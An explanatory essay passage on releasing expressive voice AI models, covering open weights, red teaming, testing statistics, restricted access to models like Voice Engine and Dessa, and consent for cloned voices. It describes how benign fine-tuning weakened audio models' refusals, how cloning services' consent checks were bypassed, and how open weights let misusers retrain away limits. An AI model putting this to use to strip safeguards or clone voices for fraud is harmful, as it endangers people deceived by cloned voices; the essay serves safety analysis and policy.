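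Creative Bloq reports a complaint that people who perform such experiments are doing the company's testing for free. The complaint has some merit. The public found the problem in three weeks, and by the arithmetic above, a few hundred internal conversations could easily have missed it. Public release is a reasonable way to learn that an avatar can't repeat a letter, but it would be a bad way to learn that a voice encourages distressed people to hurt themselves.

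### What an adversary gains from each release route

The woman with the letter A could only talk to Emma. Other release routes give an adversarial user more attempts, control over the model's instructions, a way to automate the work, or the ability to remove safeguards.

| Route | Attempts | Instructions | Automation | Removal of safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected researchers | Few people, whom the developer knows | As agreed with the developer | As agreed | Only with permission |
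| Public demonstration | Many people, often in short sessions | What the user says aloud | Awkward | No |
| Consumer product | Many people, over months | What the user says, plus a few settings | Awkward, and may cost the user the account | No |
| API | As many as the customer pays for | The customer writes the system prompt | Easy | Only those the customer runs |
| Open weights | As many as the hardware allows | Anything | Easy | Yes |

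Automated tools let a user repeat attempts to misuse a voice model at little cost. OpenAI charges five cents a minute for GPT-Live-1, so 10,000 one-minute attempts cost $500. If each attempt has an independent one-in-10,000 chance of producing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. But every attempt goes through OpenAI's servers, so the company could detect the pattern automatically and close the account long before the user had spent $500.

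A customer who writes a system prompt can give the voice a false identity before the call starts, and the person who answers the telephone never sees the prompt. The rule that Nuance Labs applies to developer prompts therefore matters more for its API than for its website, where visitors cannot write a system prompt.

With open weights, a determined misuser can retrain the model in private until the forbidden behaviour is common, instead of waiting for a rare failure. The developer's estimate of p doesn't apply to the retrained model. The misuser may not even need to retrain the model if it was published without the limit that would have prevented the misuse.

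### Sesame's open model

In late February 2025, Sesame's voices Maya and Miles attracted wide attention in a public demonstration. About two weeks later, the company published CSM-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use with few restrictions. *You can now try the AI that made Maya go viral* (Gülen, 2025) explains that Maya runs on a variant of the same technology with extra training. The published version can produce many voices but was not trained on any particular one.

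Sesame acknowledged that the model had no safeguards beyond its written guidelines, which Gülen calls an honour system. Buntz describes these guidelines as prohibitions, but the Apache licence contains no such prohibitions, and Sesame has no practical way to find out who has ignored the guidelines.

Gülen reports that a demonstration of the model on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, cloned a voice in under a minute. The cloned voice could then talk about anything, including elections and Russian propaganda, without the model refusing. The Decoder reports that the model needs a one-minute recording to clone a voice. Neither report describes a test of how convincing the clones were, such as playing them to the speaker's family or measuring how many listeners they fooled.

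It would have been hard to build refusals into a model that only reads aloud the text it is given. Sesame could have tried to train the model to use only a few fixed voices, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but anyone with the weights could then have tried to undo that training.

Sesame's rules probably influenced some people. A company that builds an audiobook service with CSM-1B would not want to damage its reputation by being caught cloning an actor's voice without permission. A curious tester may clone his own voice instead of his neighbour's. But the rules would have no effect on someone planning a fraud. Leaving Maya's and Miles's voices out of the download protected the company's own characters, but not anyone else whose voice had been recorded.

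CSM-1B was not unusual in having few safeguards. Gülen notes that Consumer Reports, the American consumer organisation, had recently warned that many widely used cloning tools lacked "meaningful" safeguards against fraud or abuse. Someone who wanted to misuse a voice model therefore had plenty of alternatives to Sesame's. This limits how much harm one can blame on a single release, but any company could use the same argument to excuse itself.

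### When harmless training weakens refusals

Someone can also remove a safeguard by accident. A company that runs a helpline for plumbers in Glasgow might download a voice model and train it further on harmless recordings of Glaswegian plumbers. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, published in April 2026, tested how such training affects a model's refusals.

The researchers trained three models that accept speech, Audio Flamingo 3, Kimi-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni, on harmless recordings. They used four sets of recordings, but only two of the models received the fourth. Before and after the training, they played the models harmful requests in a synthetic voice. The requests were the 520 AdvBench instructions that Feng and colleagues also used, plus others from a second collection, SafetyBench. A classifier then judged whether each reply was harmful.

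The researchers trained on a quarter, half or three-quarters of each set of recordings. They picked the recordings either at random or by choosing the harmless ones that most resembled harmful requests in wording, sound or the model's internal representation. The table gives the share of AdvBench requests that drew harmful replies after training on one set of spoken questions. The ranges cover the three amounts of data.

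| Model | Before training | After random recordings | After recordings the model represented as similar to harmful ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 4.6% | 2.9–32.7% | 30.0–58.1% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.7% | 13.9–24.6% | 14.8–19.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.2% | 5.2–12.3% | 8.6–37.7% |

The largest effect in the study came from training on recordings chosen for how closely their wording resembled that of dangerous ones. Kimi-Audio gave harmful replies to 24 of the 520 requests before this training and to 453 (87.1%) afterwards. This is a worst case, because a company adapting a model would not normally choose recordings this way. Training on randomly selected recordings is a better guide to what would happen to the plumbers' helpline. It still raised the rate of harmful replies in eight of the nine conditions in the table, but by unpredictable amounts. Kimi-Audio became slightly safer after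 training on half the set and much less safe after training on three-quarters of it.

The researchers think the models still recognised harmful requests but stopped refusing them. The training did not change the audio encoder, the part of each model that converts sound into numbers, so the rest of the model received the same information as before. However, an internal signal weakened in the later stages of processing. The researchers had found this signal by comparing requests the original model refused with requests it answered. The evidence is better for Audio Flamingo 3, which had originally answered 40 of the 520 requests. Qwen2.5-Omni had answered only one, so the researchers had a single answered request to compare with its refusals.

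Harmless recordings that taught the models to reason step by step before answering raised the rate less than other harmless recordings did on AdvBench, and lowered it on SafetyBench. The researchers saw models begin to comply and then correct themselves while reasoning.

One of two proposed remedies is to train on the harmless recordings that least resemble harmful requests. This left Audio Flamingo 3 safer than before in every condition. It mostly worked for Kimi-Audio when resemblance was judged by wording. It failed for Qwen2.5-Omni, whose rate of harmful replies on SafetyBench rose from 3.4% to as much as 21.3%.

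The other remedy is a system prompt that tells the model to refuse harmful requests. The researchers tried it on a badly affected version of each model, and harmful replies to AdvBench prompts fell to nearly zero. An honest company could add such a prompt in an afternoon. But it may also make the model refuse more legitimate requests, as a safety prompt did in AOR-Bench, and someone who runs the weights themselves to misuse the model can delete it.

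The company should also test the retrained model in speech, because a written test can be misleading. When the researchers trained Audio Flamingo 3 on written versions of some of the questions, its rate of harmful replies fell from 7.7% to 2.1%. When they used the recordings of the same questions, the rate rose to 20.2%. Even the spoken tests scored only the text of the replies, so they did not measure changes in the model's tone of voice.

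## Testing and access decisions before release

A developer can't make an expressive voice model impossible to misuse, so it has to decide how much protection is enough before giving people access. Four tests help with that decision.

Harm prevented is the harm that would happen without the protection, minus the harm that still happens with it. A rule that blocks many requests still prevents very little harm if the people it stops soon switch to another free tool. Burden on legitimate users includes refusals, delays, missing features and lost privacy. Feasibility is whether the developer has the money, staff and time for the protection. Reversibility is whether the developer can undo the release if the protection fails.

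The harder a release is to reverse, the more certain the developer needs to be about everything else, so a guess that is tolerable for a hosted service can be reckless for published weights. Suppose a fault harms five people a week, and the developer takes three weeks to find and fix it. On a hosted service, the fault harms about 15 people. If the developer has published the weights, it can fix its own copy, but the fault remains in other people's copies for as long as they use them.

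The table shows how the tests apply to two invented developers. One is a ten-person laboratory with a demonstration on a website, and the other is a large company adding a voice to an app with 100 million users.

| Protection | Small laboratory | Large company |
|---|---|---|
| A few fixed voices | Reasonable, since it costs little and few visitors need another voice | Reasonable, with exceptions for people who have lost their speech |
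| 500 test conversations with a person listening | Reasonable, since at five minutes each they take one person about a week | Far too few |
| Testing in 20 languages | Too expensive, so it should release in one language | Reasonable, since its users will speak all 20 |
| A live check on the sound | Reasonable if a cheap one works, and otherwise it should keep sessions short | Reasonable even if it is expensive |
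| A person reviewing every conversation | Too expensive and too intrusive | Too expensive and too intrusive |
| Keeping the weights private at first | Reasonable, since it is nearly free | Reasonable, since it is nearly free |

A laboratory that can't afford a protection can still choose a smaller release, as Nuance Labs did when it offered Emma only in English and only to adults in certain places. But a release that leaves out a language doesn't serve the people who speak it.

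It seems fair to hold Dessa, Block's voice model, to the standard of a large company, even though a small team makes it. Block's web page for the model, *Dessa*, describes its makers as a "(very) small AI research lab" and lists a lead, six researchers and three current interns. But the lab reports directly to Jack Dorsey, who runs Block, and Block spent $636 million on product development in a single quarter of 2026, according to Observer's *Block CEO Jack Dorsey Takes A.I. Tools to Market* (2026). Block could therefore afford much more testing than ten people could do.

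### What a sound test programme includes

Before testing, the developer should write down which failures would delay the release, and how many it would take. If it decides this after seeing the results, almost any result can look acceptable.

The tests need acted emotion to find what causes a bad reply, and real emotion to find out whether the problem occurs outside the laboratory. An actor can say "I'm fine" calmly and then in tears, so any consistent difference in the model's replies must come from the delivery. But actors want the listener to notice the emotion, while upset people often try to hide it. Real recordings include those half-hidden cases. A developer can't ethically frighten people to obtain them, so it has to ask users to share conversations, as OpenAI did for GPT-Live's evaluations. Such recordings seldom come in matched pairs, which makes it hard to tell what caused a bad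 reply.

Each language needs native speakers to write the requests and judge the replies. A translated script will miss local insults and frauds, and a tone that sounds brisk in one language may sound threatening in another. Accents need separate tests within each language, partly because a live check may rely on a transcript. If the speech recogniser often mistranscribes Glaswegian, the check may work well for Londoners and badly for people in Glasgow.

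Tests should include long conversations because, as VoxSafeBench found, limits can give way under sustained pressure. Some failures can't appear in a short test. To see whether a voice encourages emotional reliance, for example, testers have to come back day after day, with the product's memory switched on if it has one. Simulated users can hold many more of these conversations than people can, but a person should listen to a sample.

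In a full-duplex system, testers should also talk over the model, fall silent and change their minds halfway through a sentence. A model that declines a request when uninterrupted might fail to maintain the refusal when someone interrupts. A cough can also make the model stop partway through a helpful answer.

Finally, the developer should run the same tests with and without live checks. Suppose testers make 1,000 difficult requests, the trained limits fail on 40, and a live check stops 30 of those failures. A test of the whole system would find only ten failures and would not show how heavily the model depends on the check. If the developer later published the weights, people who downloaded the model without the check would get all 40 failures. Comparing the two sets of results also shows which failures the check misses, and these may have something in common, such as harmless words in a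 menacing voice.

### Why 500 clean tests leave room for a 0.6% failure rate

If a model's true failure rate is p, the chance of a clean result in 500 independent tests is (1 − p)^500.

| True failure rate | Chance of no failures in 500 tests |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 61% |
| 0.3% | 22% |
| 0.6% | 5% |
| 1% | 0.7% |

A model that fails once in 1,000 conversations would usually pass. A model that fails once in 100 almost never would, so a clean result is good evidence against a rate that high. By convention, statisticians often draw the line at 5%. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of p that solves

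(1 − p)^500 = 0.05

which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/500), or about 0.6%. A handy shortcut is to divide three by the number of tests, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

The 0.6% is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it, since the true rate could be zero. If the rate were higher than 0.6%, all 500 tests would pass less than 5% of the time. This is different from a 95% chance that the rate is below 0.6%. At a rate of 0.6%, 50,000 public conversations would produce about 300 failures. If one of the 500 tests fails, the limit rises to just under 1%.

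The 0.6% limit assumes that the tests are independent. If a developer writes ten scripts and runs each one 50 times, but the model reacts to a given script the same way every time, the developer has really done ten tests, and the limit is 26%. If the developer instead splits 500 different conversations equally among ten languages, the 0.6% limit applies to the mixture, but each language gets only 50 tests, which can't rule out a failure rate of 5.8% in that language.

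If the person or program scoring the replies detects only half the failures, the limit doubles to about 1.2%. The figure applies only to conversations like those in the test, so five hundred chats about the weather would provide almost no evidence about fraud.

### GPT-Live's red teaming

Red teaming is an organised attempt to make a system fail so that its developer can correct the failures. OpenAI's staff and outside testers red-teamed GPT-Live in several languages. They began before the models had any safety training, which gave OpenAI a baseline, and did two more rounds as the company improved the safeguards. They tested the models with the live checks off.

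The test categories included child-like voices, impersonation, identifying speakers, inferring sensitive traits, self-harm, emotional reliance, scams and manipulation, and altered audio. Based on the early results, OpenAI concentrated on sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm. The model's handling of voice cloning and impersonation already complied with OpenAI's policies. OpenAI reports that its fixes proved robust in later rounds of testing.

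The baseline is the best part of this design because without one, a developer that sees good behaviour after safety training can't tell whether the training produced it. The developer may also train against a problem the model never had and cause more over-refusal. The voice cloning result is plausible. According to *One model talks another one thinks*, GPT-Live has nine preset voices, and a model trained mainly to speak in those voices may have had little ability to copy anyone else's.

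OpenAI gives only examples of its problem areas and compliant areas, so the results for other categories are unclear, including scams and child-like voices, where a failure could be very serious. The system card also omits how many people took part, how long they spent, which languages they used, and how many attempts they made and how many succeeded in each round. It includes no red-teaming results with the live checks on.

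These omissions make "robust" hard to interpret. Zero failures in 50 independent attempts is consistent with a failure rate as high as 5.8%, compared with 0.06% for zero failures in 5,000. Emotional reliance was among the risks OpenAI worked on, yet GPT-Live-1 scored lower on it than its predecessor in the production evaluation, though not significantly. OpenAI has a good reason to keep successful attack methods secret, but publishing the number of attempts and failures would help an attacker very little.

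### OpenAI's preview of Voice Engine

Voice Engine is an OpenAI model that copies someone's voice from a 15-second recording and uses it to read text aloud. In March 2024, OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* announced that the company would preview the model but not release it widely. OpenAI had been testing it privately with trusted partners since late 2023, under rules on consent and disclosure. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Previews New Audio Tool That Can Read Text, Mimic Voices* reported that about ten developers had access. OpenAI had planned to admit up to 100 through an application process, but changed its mind after hearing from policymakers, industry experts, educators and creative workers.

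The partners with access to Voice Engine included Dimagi, which makes tools for community health workers, and Livox, which makes a communication app for people with disabilities. Doctors at a Rhode Island health system used Voice Engine to restore the voice of a young patient with a brain tumour, working from a video she had made for a school project. Other patients would presumably have wanted the same help, but the restriction on access kept them from getting it.

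OpenAI said any broadly released service should verify that the original speaker is knowingly adding their voice, and should refuse voices too similar to those of prominent people. OpenAI also urged banks to stop accepting a voice as proof of identity.

OpenAI withheld custom voices, not the whole model. *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (June 2024) explained that Voice Engine had powered ChatGPT's voice since September 2023 and an API with six preset voices since November 2023. Custom voices were still not widely available, and OpenAI said it would restrict GPT-4o to preset voices too. More than two years later, when it opened GPT-Live-1 to other companies, it still offered custom voices only on application. Withholding this one feature seems sensible because it kept most of the benefit for ordinary users, who rarely need a particular person's voice, and limited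 the riskiest use to people OpenAI had vetted.

A commentator for GZERO Media objected that nobody needed a limited test to understand the risks, because callers had already impersonated President Biden and criminals had already sent parents messages in what sounded like their children's voices. The objection is right about the risks in general, but a trial can still show whether the safeguards work, for instance whether the consent rules are practical. OpenAI could learn a good deal from the preview about the benefits of custom voices but rather little about their misuse, because ten hand-picked partners who have agreed to the rules are a poor sample of the people who will try to break them.

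### Block's restricted access to Dessa

Block announced Dessa on 23 October 2026 and offered early access to a small group of AI safety researchers, asking them to "find the risks we haven't anticipated". OpenAI had given Voice Engine to organisations that wanted to build something with it, and such organisations are less likely to find risks than researchers who are looking for them.

Block reports that Dessa chooses its own voice and personality, and that it speaks louder when asked, although nobody taught it to. Speaking louder is harmless, but it suggests that the model may have other abilities its makers don't know about. Before release, testers would want to find out whether it could settle on a child's voice or the voice of somebody in its training recordings.

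Block has not explained how it chooses the researchers or whether they may publish their findings without its approval. It also hasn't made clear whether they talk to Dessa on Block's machines or receive a copy. A leaked copy would be hard to withdraw, because Dessa runs on a high-end MacBook Pro and a misuser could run it at home.

The restriction still seems to be in place. In October, The Indian Express described a waiting list, with no API, downloadable weights or published evaluation. EconoTimes' *Block Limits Dessa Early Access to AI Safety Researchers* (2026) adds that Block gave no release date and did not disclose the model's size or the amount of training data. In early November, Blaze Media's *Twitter founder's new talking bot nails human speech* (2026) was still judging Dessa by the company's demonstrations. As of the start of December, the researchers do not appear to have released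 any findings, nor does Block appear to have announced wider access. Six weeks is not long for a careful study, so the lack of findings is not evidence that the model is either safe or dangerous.

Qualified developers can apply for early access to NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 VoiceChat, a full-duplex model with 12 billion parameters. Early access includes weights they can inspect and guidance on training the model further.

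| Release | Who gets access | What they can do | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice Engine | About ten trusted partners | Build products with custom voices | Yes, though patients could lose their voices again |
| Dessa | A small group of safety researchers | Look for unexpected risks | Yes, unless researchers have copies |
| Nemotron 3 VoiceChat | Qualified developers | Inspect the model and retrain it | Only by admitting nobody else |

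NVIDIA's arrangement allows the most thorough research, since some faults appear only after retraining. It also requires the most trust, because once a developer has the weights, NVIDIA has to rely on its contract with the developer.

### The robotic voice as a warning

Croucher (2026) argues in the Newsweek article *The robotic voice was a safety feature. Now it's gone* that for decades, listeners could tell at once from a robotic voice that nobody was there. Dessa removes that warning, which is a reason to worry about any release of a model like it. It may comfort lonely people and make telephone helplines easier for the elderly to use, but the same warmth will lower a victim's guard when the caller is a criminal.

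Croucher also cites a 2012 paper by Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research, which explained why fraudsters send absurd emails about Nigerian princes. Answering replies takes time, so an outlandish story helps by deterring everyone except the most gullible. Croucher argues that software that can talk endlessly removes this time constraint, making everyone a target.

Some evidence suggests that robotic voices did serve as a warning. In *AI Voices Are Making Swatting Calls Harder To Detect*, Gowdy quotes Mel Maier, head of an American association of emergency communications officials. Maier says the voices in hoax emergency calls used to be easy to recognise, but now pause and say "uh" like anyone else. In a survey with 766 responses, about 14% of dispatchers reported being targeted with AI tools. The true figure could be higher or lower, because dispatchers must sometimes be guessing if the voices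 are now so natural.

A robotic voice could alert people to a machine caller but not to a human swindler. As long as machines sounded robotic, convincing scam calls were expensive because a person had to make each one. This fits Croucher's point about scale better than his claim that a robotic voice was one of the last easy ways to know who is on the line.

AI voices had largely lost the robotic sound that warned listeners before Dessa arrived, judging by the listeners in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, who could not pick out the synthetic callers. In *AIs and Robots Should Sound Robotic* (Schneier on Security, early 2025), Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan proposed that companies restore this warning by passing AI voices through a ring modulator, the device that gave the Daleks in *Doctor Who* their metallic sound. They concede that scammers won't comply. If every honest company did, people might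 come to assume that any natural voice was human, which would make a scammer's natural-sounding AI voice more convincing than it is today.

Croucher's argument is therefore a good reason to worry about natural voices in general, but a weaker reason to withhold Dessa. He recommends that families agree on a secret word, as the FBI suggests, and this precaution does not depend on withholding anything.

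### Is withholding a model futile?

The argument for withholding a new voice model is that releasing it would let people do harm that is difficult today, and that nobody can recall its weights after publication. Waiting would give the developer time to test the model and everyone else time to prepare.

Opponents of withholding models argue that people who want to do harm will use the ones anyone can already download, so withholding one more prevents almost nothing. They also say it deprives honest users and researchers and leaves the technology in the hands of a few companies. When Sesame published its open model in 2025, The Decoder concluded that open development had made precautions like OpenAI's largely ineffective.

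Much depends on marginal risk, the harm people would do with the new model minus the harm they would do without it. Some existing models have specifications similar to Dessa's. Standard Intelligence's *hertz-dev*, for example, is an open full-duplex model with 8.5 billion parameters, trained on audio alone. But the comparison has to cover what matters to a misuser, which is whether a model is convincing, keeps to a story and runs on the available hardware. Nobody has published a comparison of the models in those respects.

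Dessa's demonstrations suggest that it would be of little use to a fraudster, who needs a caller that sticks to a script. Block says nobody steers Dessa in the demonstrations, and in a guessing game that Blaze Media describes, it was asked to name one object and guessed a notebook and a pen together. Anyone can already download PersonaPlex, which takes a written role and a voice sample. Releasing Dessa's weights might still add to the risk, because other people could train it to follow instructions, much as NVIDIA's researchers did with Moshi.

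Parts of a fraud other than persuading the victim can already be automated. In a 2024 University of Illinois study reported by EconoTimes, voice agents built on GPT-4o with access to a web browser completed 36% of simulated scams. The study did not test whether the agents could persuade a victim. A more convincing voice could supply that persuasion, and it may be more dangerous because the other parts can already be automated.

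The futility argument also has a flaw that appears only when several companies use it. Suppose each of ten releases makes fraud 5% more productive than it was with the models already available. Each company can truthfully say its own contribution was small, but after all ten releases, fraud is about 63% more productive (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63). The argument also assumes that everyone who misuses a model is determined, but some people are merely bored or angry and will use whatever is easiest. Making the most convincing model harder to get probably stops some of them.

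The strongest argument for withholding a model is that publishing its weights can't be undone. A developer that waits can still publish later, so waiting is valuable while there are still tests to run. This doesn't justify keeping a model secret forever, because the developer will eventually have learned most of what it is going to learn. A hosted release can be undone, but doing so can harm people who rely on it. For example, the young patient whose voice was restored with Voice Engine could lose it again if OpenAI switched the model off.

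Delaying a release gains only limited time. In 2019 the original Dessa, a Toronto start-up whose former members founded Block's laboratory, built a fake voice of the podcaster Joe Rogan and withheld the model. By 2025, only about a year after OpenAI's preview, anyone could download Sesame's model and clone a voice. A year's delay is nearly worthless unless banks use it to stop accepting voices as proof of identity, which the developer can request but can't require.

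Research access is the best argument for publishing weights. In the study that found harmless training could weaken refusals, researchers had to retrain the models and examine their internal signals, which nobody can do just by talking to a model. But perhaps only a few hundred people need copies for such research, and publication gives them to everyone. If access is restricted, the company chooses its own examiners, and it may prefer friendly ones or overlook those at small universities and in poorer countries. It would help if the company published its criteria for access and promised to let researchers report their findings after it has had time to fix the faults.

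The worry about concentrated power is also partly justified. OpenAI decided which organisations could use Voice Engine to restore patients' voices. A company that withholds a model from the public can also still use it. In October 2026 Block launched a restaurant kiosk that takes orders by voice, Observer reports. There is no public sign that the kiosk uses Dessa, but Block could put Dessa in its own products while outsiders wait for permission to examine it. Open weights would prevent that monopoly, but they would also make the same voice available to any fraudster with a good laptop.

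The reasonable course is for Block to keep Dessa's weights private while the researchers work, and to publish their findings and the number of tests they ran. If they find that Dessa is no more useful for fraud than PersonaPlex, even after retraining, safety will be a poor reason to withhold it from the public. If a few days of retraining enable it to keep a frightened parent on the phone, Block should not publish the weights, whatever other models are available to download.

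## Consent, disclosure and marking of synthetic voices

Keeping Dessa private would not stop anyone from copying a voice with tools already public. Those who offer or use such tools should get permission from the person whose voice they copy, tell the listener that the voice is synthetic, and mark the recording so that others can trace it later. People often confuse these duties, but meeting one does nothing to meet the others.

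### One fraudulent call

Suppose a man finds a holiday video that Ruth posted online and uses a cloning service to copy her voice. He then calls her father and has the cloned voice sob and ask for €4,000. Ruth never agreed to this, her father doesn't know he is listening to software, and afterwards the police have only a recording of the call.

If Ruth had agreed to let the man use her voice in the trick, he would still have deceived her father. If he had instead posted a clip, clearly labelled as AI, in which her voice insulted her employer, he would have wronged Ruth without deceiving his listeners. A mark in the recording would not have protected Ruth or her father at the time, though it might lead the police to the service he used.

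| Measure | Duty it serves | In the call to Ruth's father |
|---|---|---|
| Preset voices | Permission | The man cannot get Ruth's voice from this service |
| Spoken verification | Permission | The service asks Ruth to read a sentence aloud, and she isn't there |
| Blocked list of public figures | Permission | No help, since Ruth isn't famous |
| Voice-match classifier | Permission | Cuts off a preset voice that drifts towards Ruth's, but has no use on a service that clones on purpose |
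| Spoken disclosure | Notice | Warns her father, unless the man leaves it out |
| Synthetic-speech detector | Notice or tracing | Might warn her father during the call, or help the police afterwards |
| Audio watermark | Tracing | Might tell the police which service made the voice |

Consent and disclosure are also separate problems when the speaker is dead. ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning company, offers the voices of film stars such as Judy Garland and James Dean. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *ElevenLabs’ Latest Release Highlights the Issue of Digital Necromancy* quotes the center's internet ethics director, Irina Raicu, who objects to the lack of consent and to how easy it is to mislead people about what the stars said. An heir's permission might partly address the lack of consent, but listeners could still be misled if they weren't told that the voice was synthetic.

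### Preset voices and the voice-match classifier

A company that offers only preset voices needs permission from only a few people. OpenAI began choosing the voices for ChatGPT in May 2023, with help from talent agencies and casting directors. For its 2023 text-to-speech API, it made 15-second samples with professional actors. Users could pick a voice but not upload one.

A speech-to-speech model can unintentionally stop using its preset voice. While testing GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI saw rare cases of the model imitating the user's voice. The company trained the model to keep to its assigned voice and built a separate classifier that compared the output with that voice as the model spoke. If the two didn't match, the system blocked the audio and ended the conversation.

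In OpenAI's tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation (a recall of 1.0). Its precision was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages, so four or five of every 100 alarms were false. The test samples included other preset voices, clips in which the model had picked up a voice from the prompt, and various human speakers. OpenAI did not say how many samples it used. If there were 100 deviations, a classifier that misses 3% of them on average would still catch them all about one time in 20.

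Precision also depends on how many ordinary conversations the test contains. If a test had equal numbers of deviating and ordinary conversations, a precision of 0.96 would mean that the classifier wrongly stopped about 4% of the ordinary ones. That rate would be far too high for a telephone service, so OpenAI's test probably had a different mix, but the published figures aren't enough to work out how often a real user would lose a call. OpenAI warned that people speaking languages other than English might have more unnecessary disconnections.

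The classifier checked only whose voice the model was using, so the model could have produced sobbing or threats in an actor's voice without triggering the classifier. OpenAI still relies on preset voices for GPT-Live in 2026.

### Verifying the speaker

A cloning service can't rely on preset voices, because its customers want to copy a particular voice, but it can use spoken verification. The speaker reads aloud a new sentence shown by the service, and software checks that the words are right and that the voice matches the sample. Typically, a neural network turns each recording into a list of numbers, and the service accepts the pair if the lists are close enough. Requiring a very close match will turn away people with a cold, but too lenient a threshold may let someone pass as their sister.

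Even a perfect match shows only that Ruth read the sentence. Her brother might have told her it was for a party game. In 2024, OpenAI proposed checking that speakers are knowingly adding their voices, but software can't easily do this.

The same comparison can enforce a blocked list of prominent people, which OpenAI's proposal called a "no-go voice list" (quoted in AIwire, 2024). But a longer list produces more false matches. Suppose a service compares each new customer with 1,000 famous voices, and each comparison has a one-in-10,000 chance of a false match. If the comparisons were independent, about 9.5% of honest customers would falsely match at least one famous voice. The service would need to let them appeal.

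Partners who previewed OpenAI's Voice Engine in 2024 had to get the original speaker's explicit approval and could not impersonate anyone without consent. They also had to tell listeners that the voices were AI-generated. OpenAI watermarked the audio and monitored how the partners used it. The company could enforce these rules because it knew who every partner was.

### What Consumer Reports found

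In March 2025, Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* found that four of six companies offering voice cloning to the public failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. Its researchers tried to clone a Consumer Reports employee's voice from existing audio. IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025) reports that ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo only required the researchers to tick a box or make a similar declaration that they had the right to clone the voice.

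Resemble AI asked for a recording made on the spot, but NBC Miami reports that the researchers easily got around this. Descript asked the speaker to record a specific consent statement. NBC Miami calls that safeguard "somewhat effective", while IT Brew reports that Consumer Reports considered it easy to bypass. Both descriptions can be true, because a check can stop a casual prankster and still be easy for a determined person to bypass.

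Claburn also reports that Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript required only a name and an email address to open an account. Three of the six services therefore had neither a real consent check nor much information about their users. If the man who copied Ruth's voice had used one of these three, the police might trace the recording to the service and find that he had registered under a false name.

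The test was small, but one successful copy is enough to show that a tick-box doesn't verify anything. The test does not show how often criminals used these services, and the companies may have changed their checks since.

Many companies' terms forbid deception. ElevenLabs prohibits impersonation that could deceive people or damage someone's reputation, and ConductAtlas' *Impersonation of Real Individuals*, part of a database of company policies, counts similar clauses on 142 of 352 platforms. But people whose voices are copied can complain under such a clause only once they know about the copy.

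### Emma's licence

Nuance Labs got permission for its avatar Emma by hiring Courtney Goffney, a 29-year-old actress and dancer from California, who told Skinner that she won the part through an audition. HeadTopics' *La IA Emma pierde el control al repetir la letra A* describes a video in which she says she granted a paid, limited licence rather than selling her identity permanently. She also chose the name Emma.

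In a television interview quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI avatar Emma malfunctions in spooky video*, Goffney said Emma borrows her cadence and mannerisms. She ruled out race, religion and politics as topics to keep "my identity and my career in a safe place apart from Emma". This is sensible, because viewers could otherwise mistake what an avatar with her face says for her own opinions.

The limits she has described cover only subject matter, so they would not have kept Emma from shrieking in a voice based on hers when a user asked for 100 A's. A performer who licenses an expressive voice might therefore also want a say in how it sounds, for example by ruling out screams or sexual speech.

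It is also unclear how long Goffney's licence lasts and whether she can withdraw it. An agreement between the American performers' union SAG-AFTRA and the voice company Replica shows what a contract can include. It set minimum terms for voices in video games and required consent and negotiation over how a company uses a performer's digital double. It also let performers opt out of further use in new works, which is valuable because nobody can foresee everything an avatar will say.

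### What one person's consent cannot settle

Criticism of Emma continued despite Goffney's permission. Black Enterprise reports that Danyale Freeman, writing in *EBONY* magazine, accused Nuance Labs of reproducing stereotypes of Black women and called Emma, at worst, an example of "technological slavery". Critics also noticed that nobody in the company's introductory video appeared to be Black.

In *Meet Emma, The Black Woman AI Persona Raising Questions About Race*, Rodgers concedes that one video cannot show who works at a company, but he asks what part Black women played in shaping Emma's personality, beyond one actress's licence. Goffney evidently contributed her expressions and ways of reacting, but the company has said less about who decided what kind of character Emma would be.

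Goffney and Freeman judge some of the same behaviour differently. Goffney likes that Emma pushes back when people are rude, while Freeman objects to the avatar's "conveniently witty demeanor". Both can be right, since a manner that is natural in one woman may become a caricature when a company builds it into a product that millions can watch.

Other cases show how complaints about permission differ from complaints about representation. Black Enterprise's *TikTok And Instagram Nix AI-Influencers That Cosplay Black Women* (2026) describes a 21-year-old creator in Sierra Leone who found an AI-generated Black woman copying her dance video move for move. Her complaint was about permission, since nobody had asked her. The makers of FN Meka, a virtual rapper, claimed that an anonymous Black man provided the voice, but his participation did not resolve the complaint about representation. The Swaddle's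 *An AI Rapper Perpetuated Racist Stereotypes, Showing How Tech Commodifies Culture* reports that the record label Capitol dropped the character after activists condemned it as a collection of stereotypes.

Howard University's work with Google puts a community institution in control of voice recordings. Black Enterprise's *Howard University And Google Are Teaching AI To Understand Black Voices* (2026) reports that they collected more than 600 hours of African American English from speakers in 32 states. Howard owns the recordings and decides who may license them. At first, only historically Black colleges and universities may do so, although Google can also use the recordings. The recordings are for speech recognition, and a university doesn't speak for every Black American. But Howard's researchers met community members and discussed their concerns before recording them, and Nuance Labs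 could do the same before designing a character.

Goffney's consent is still valid, because she can license her own face and voice, and it would be patronising to tell her otherwise. But she cannot agree on behalf of other Black women to how a company portrays them, so a developer needs her consent and should also seek criticism from people it isn't paying to play the part.

### How an audio watermark works

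An audio watermark is a signal hidden in generated sound that lets software recognise it as synthetic. A simple version adds a secret pattern of tiny changes to the sound wave. Let xᵢ be one measurement of the original sound, kᵢ a secret value of +1 or −1 chosen at random, and ε the size of the change. The marked sound is

yᵢ = xᵢ + εkᵢ

To look for the mark, the detector multiplies each of the n measurements by its secret value and takes the average:

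c = (1/n)Σyᵢkᵢ = ε + (1/n)Σxᵢkᵢ

The changes all add up because kᵢ² is always 1. The speech is unrelated to the pattern, so it mostly cancels out, leaving random noise with standard deviation σ/√n, where σ measures the loudness of the speech. In an unmarked recording, only this noise remains.

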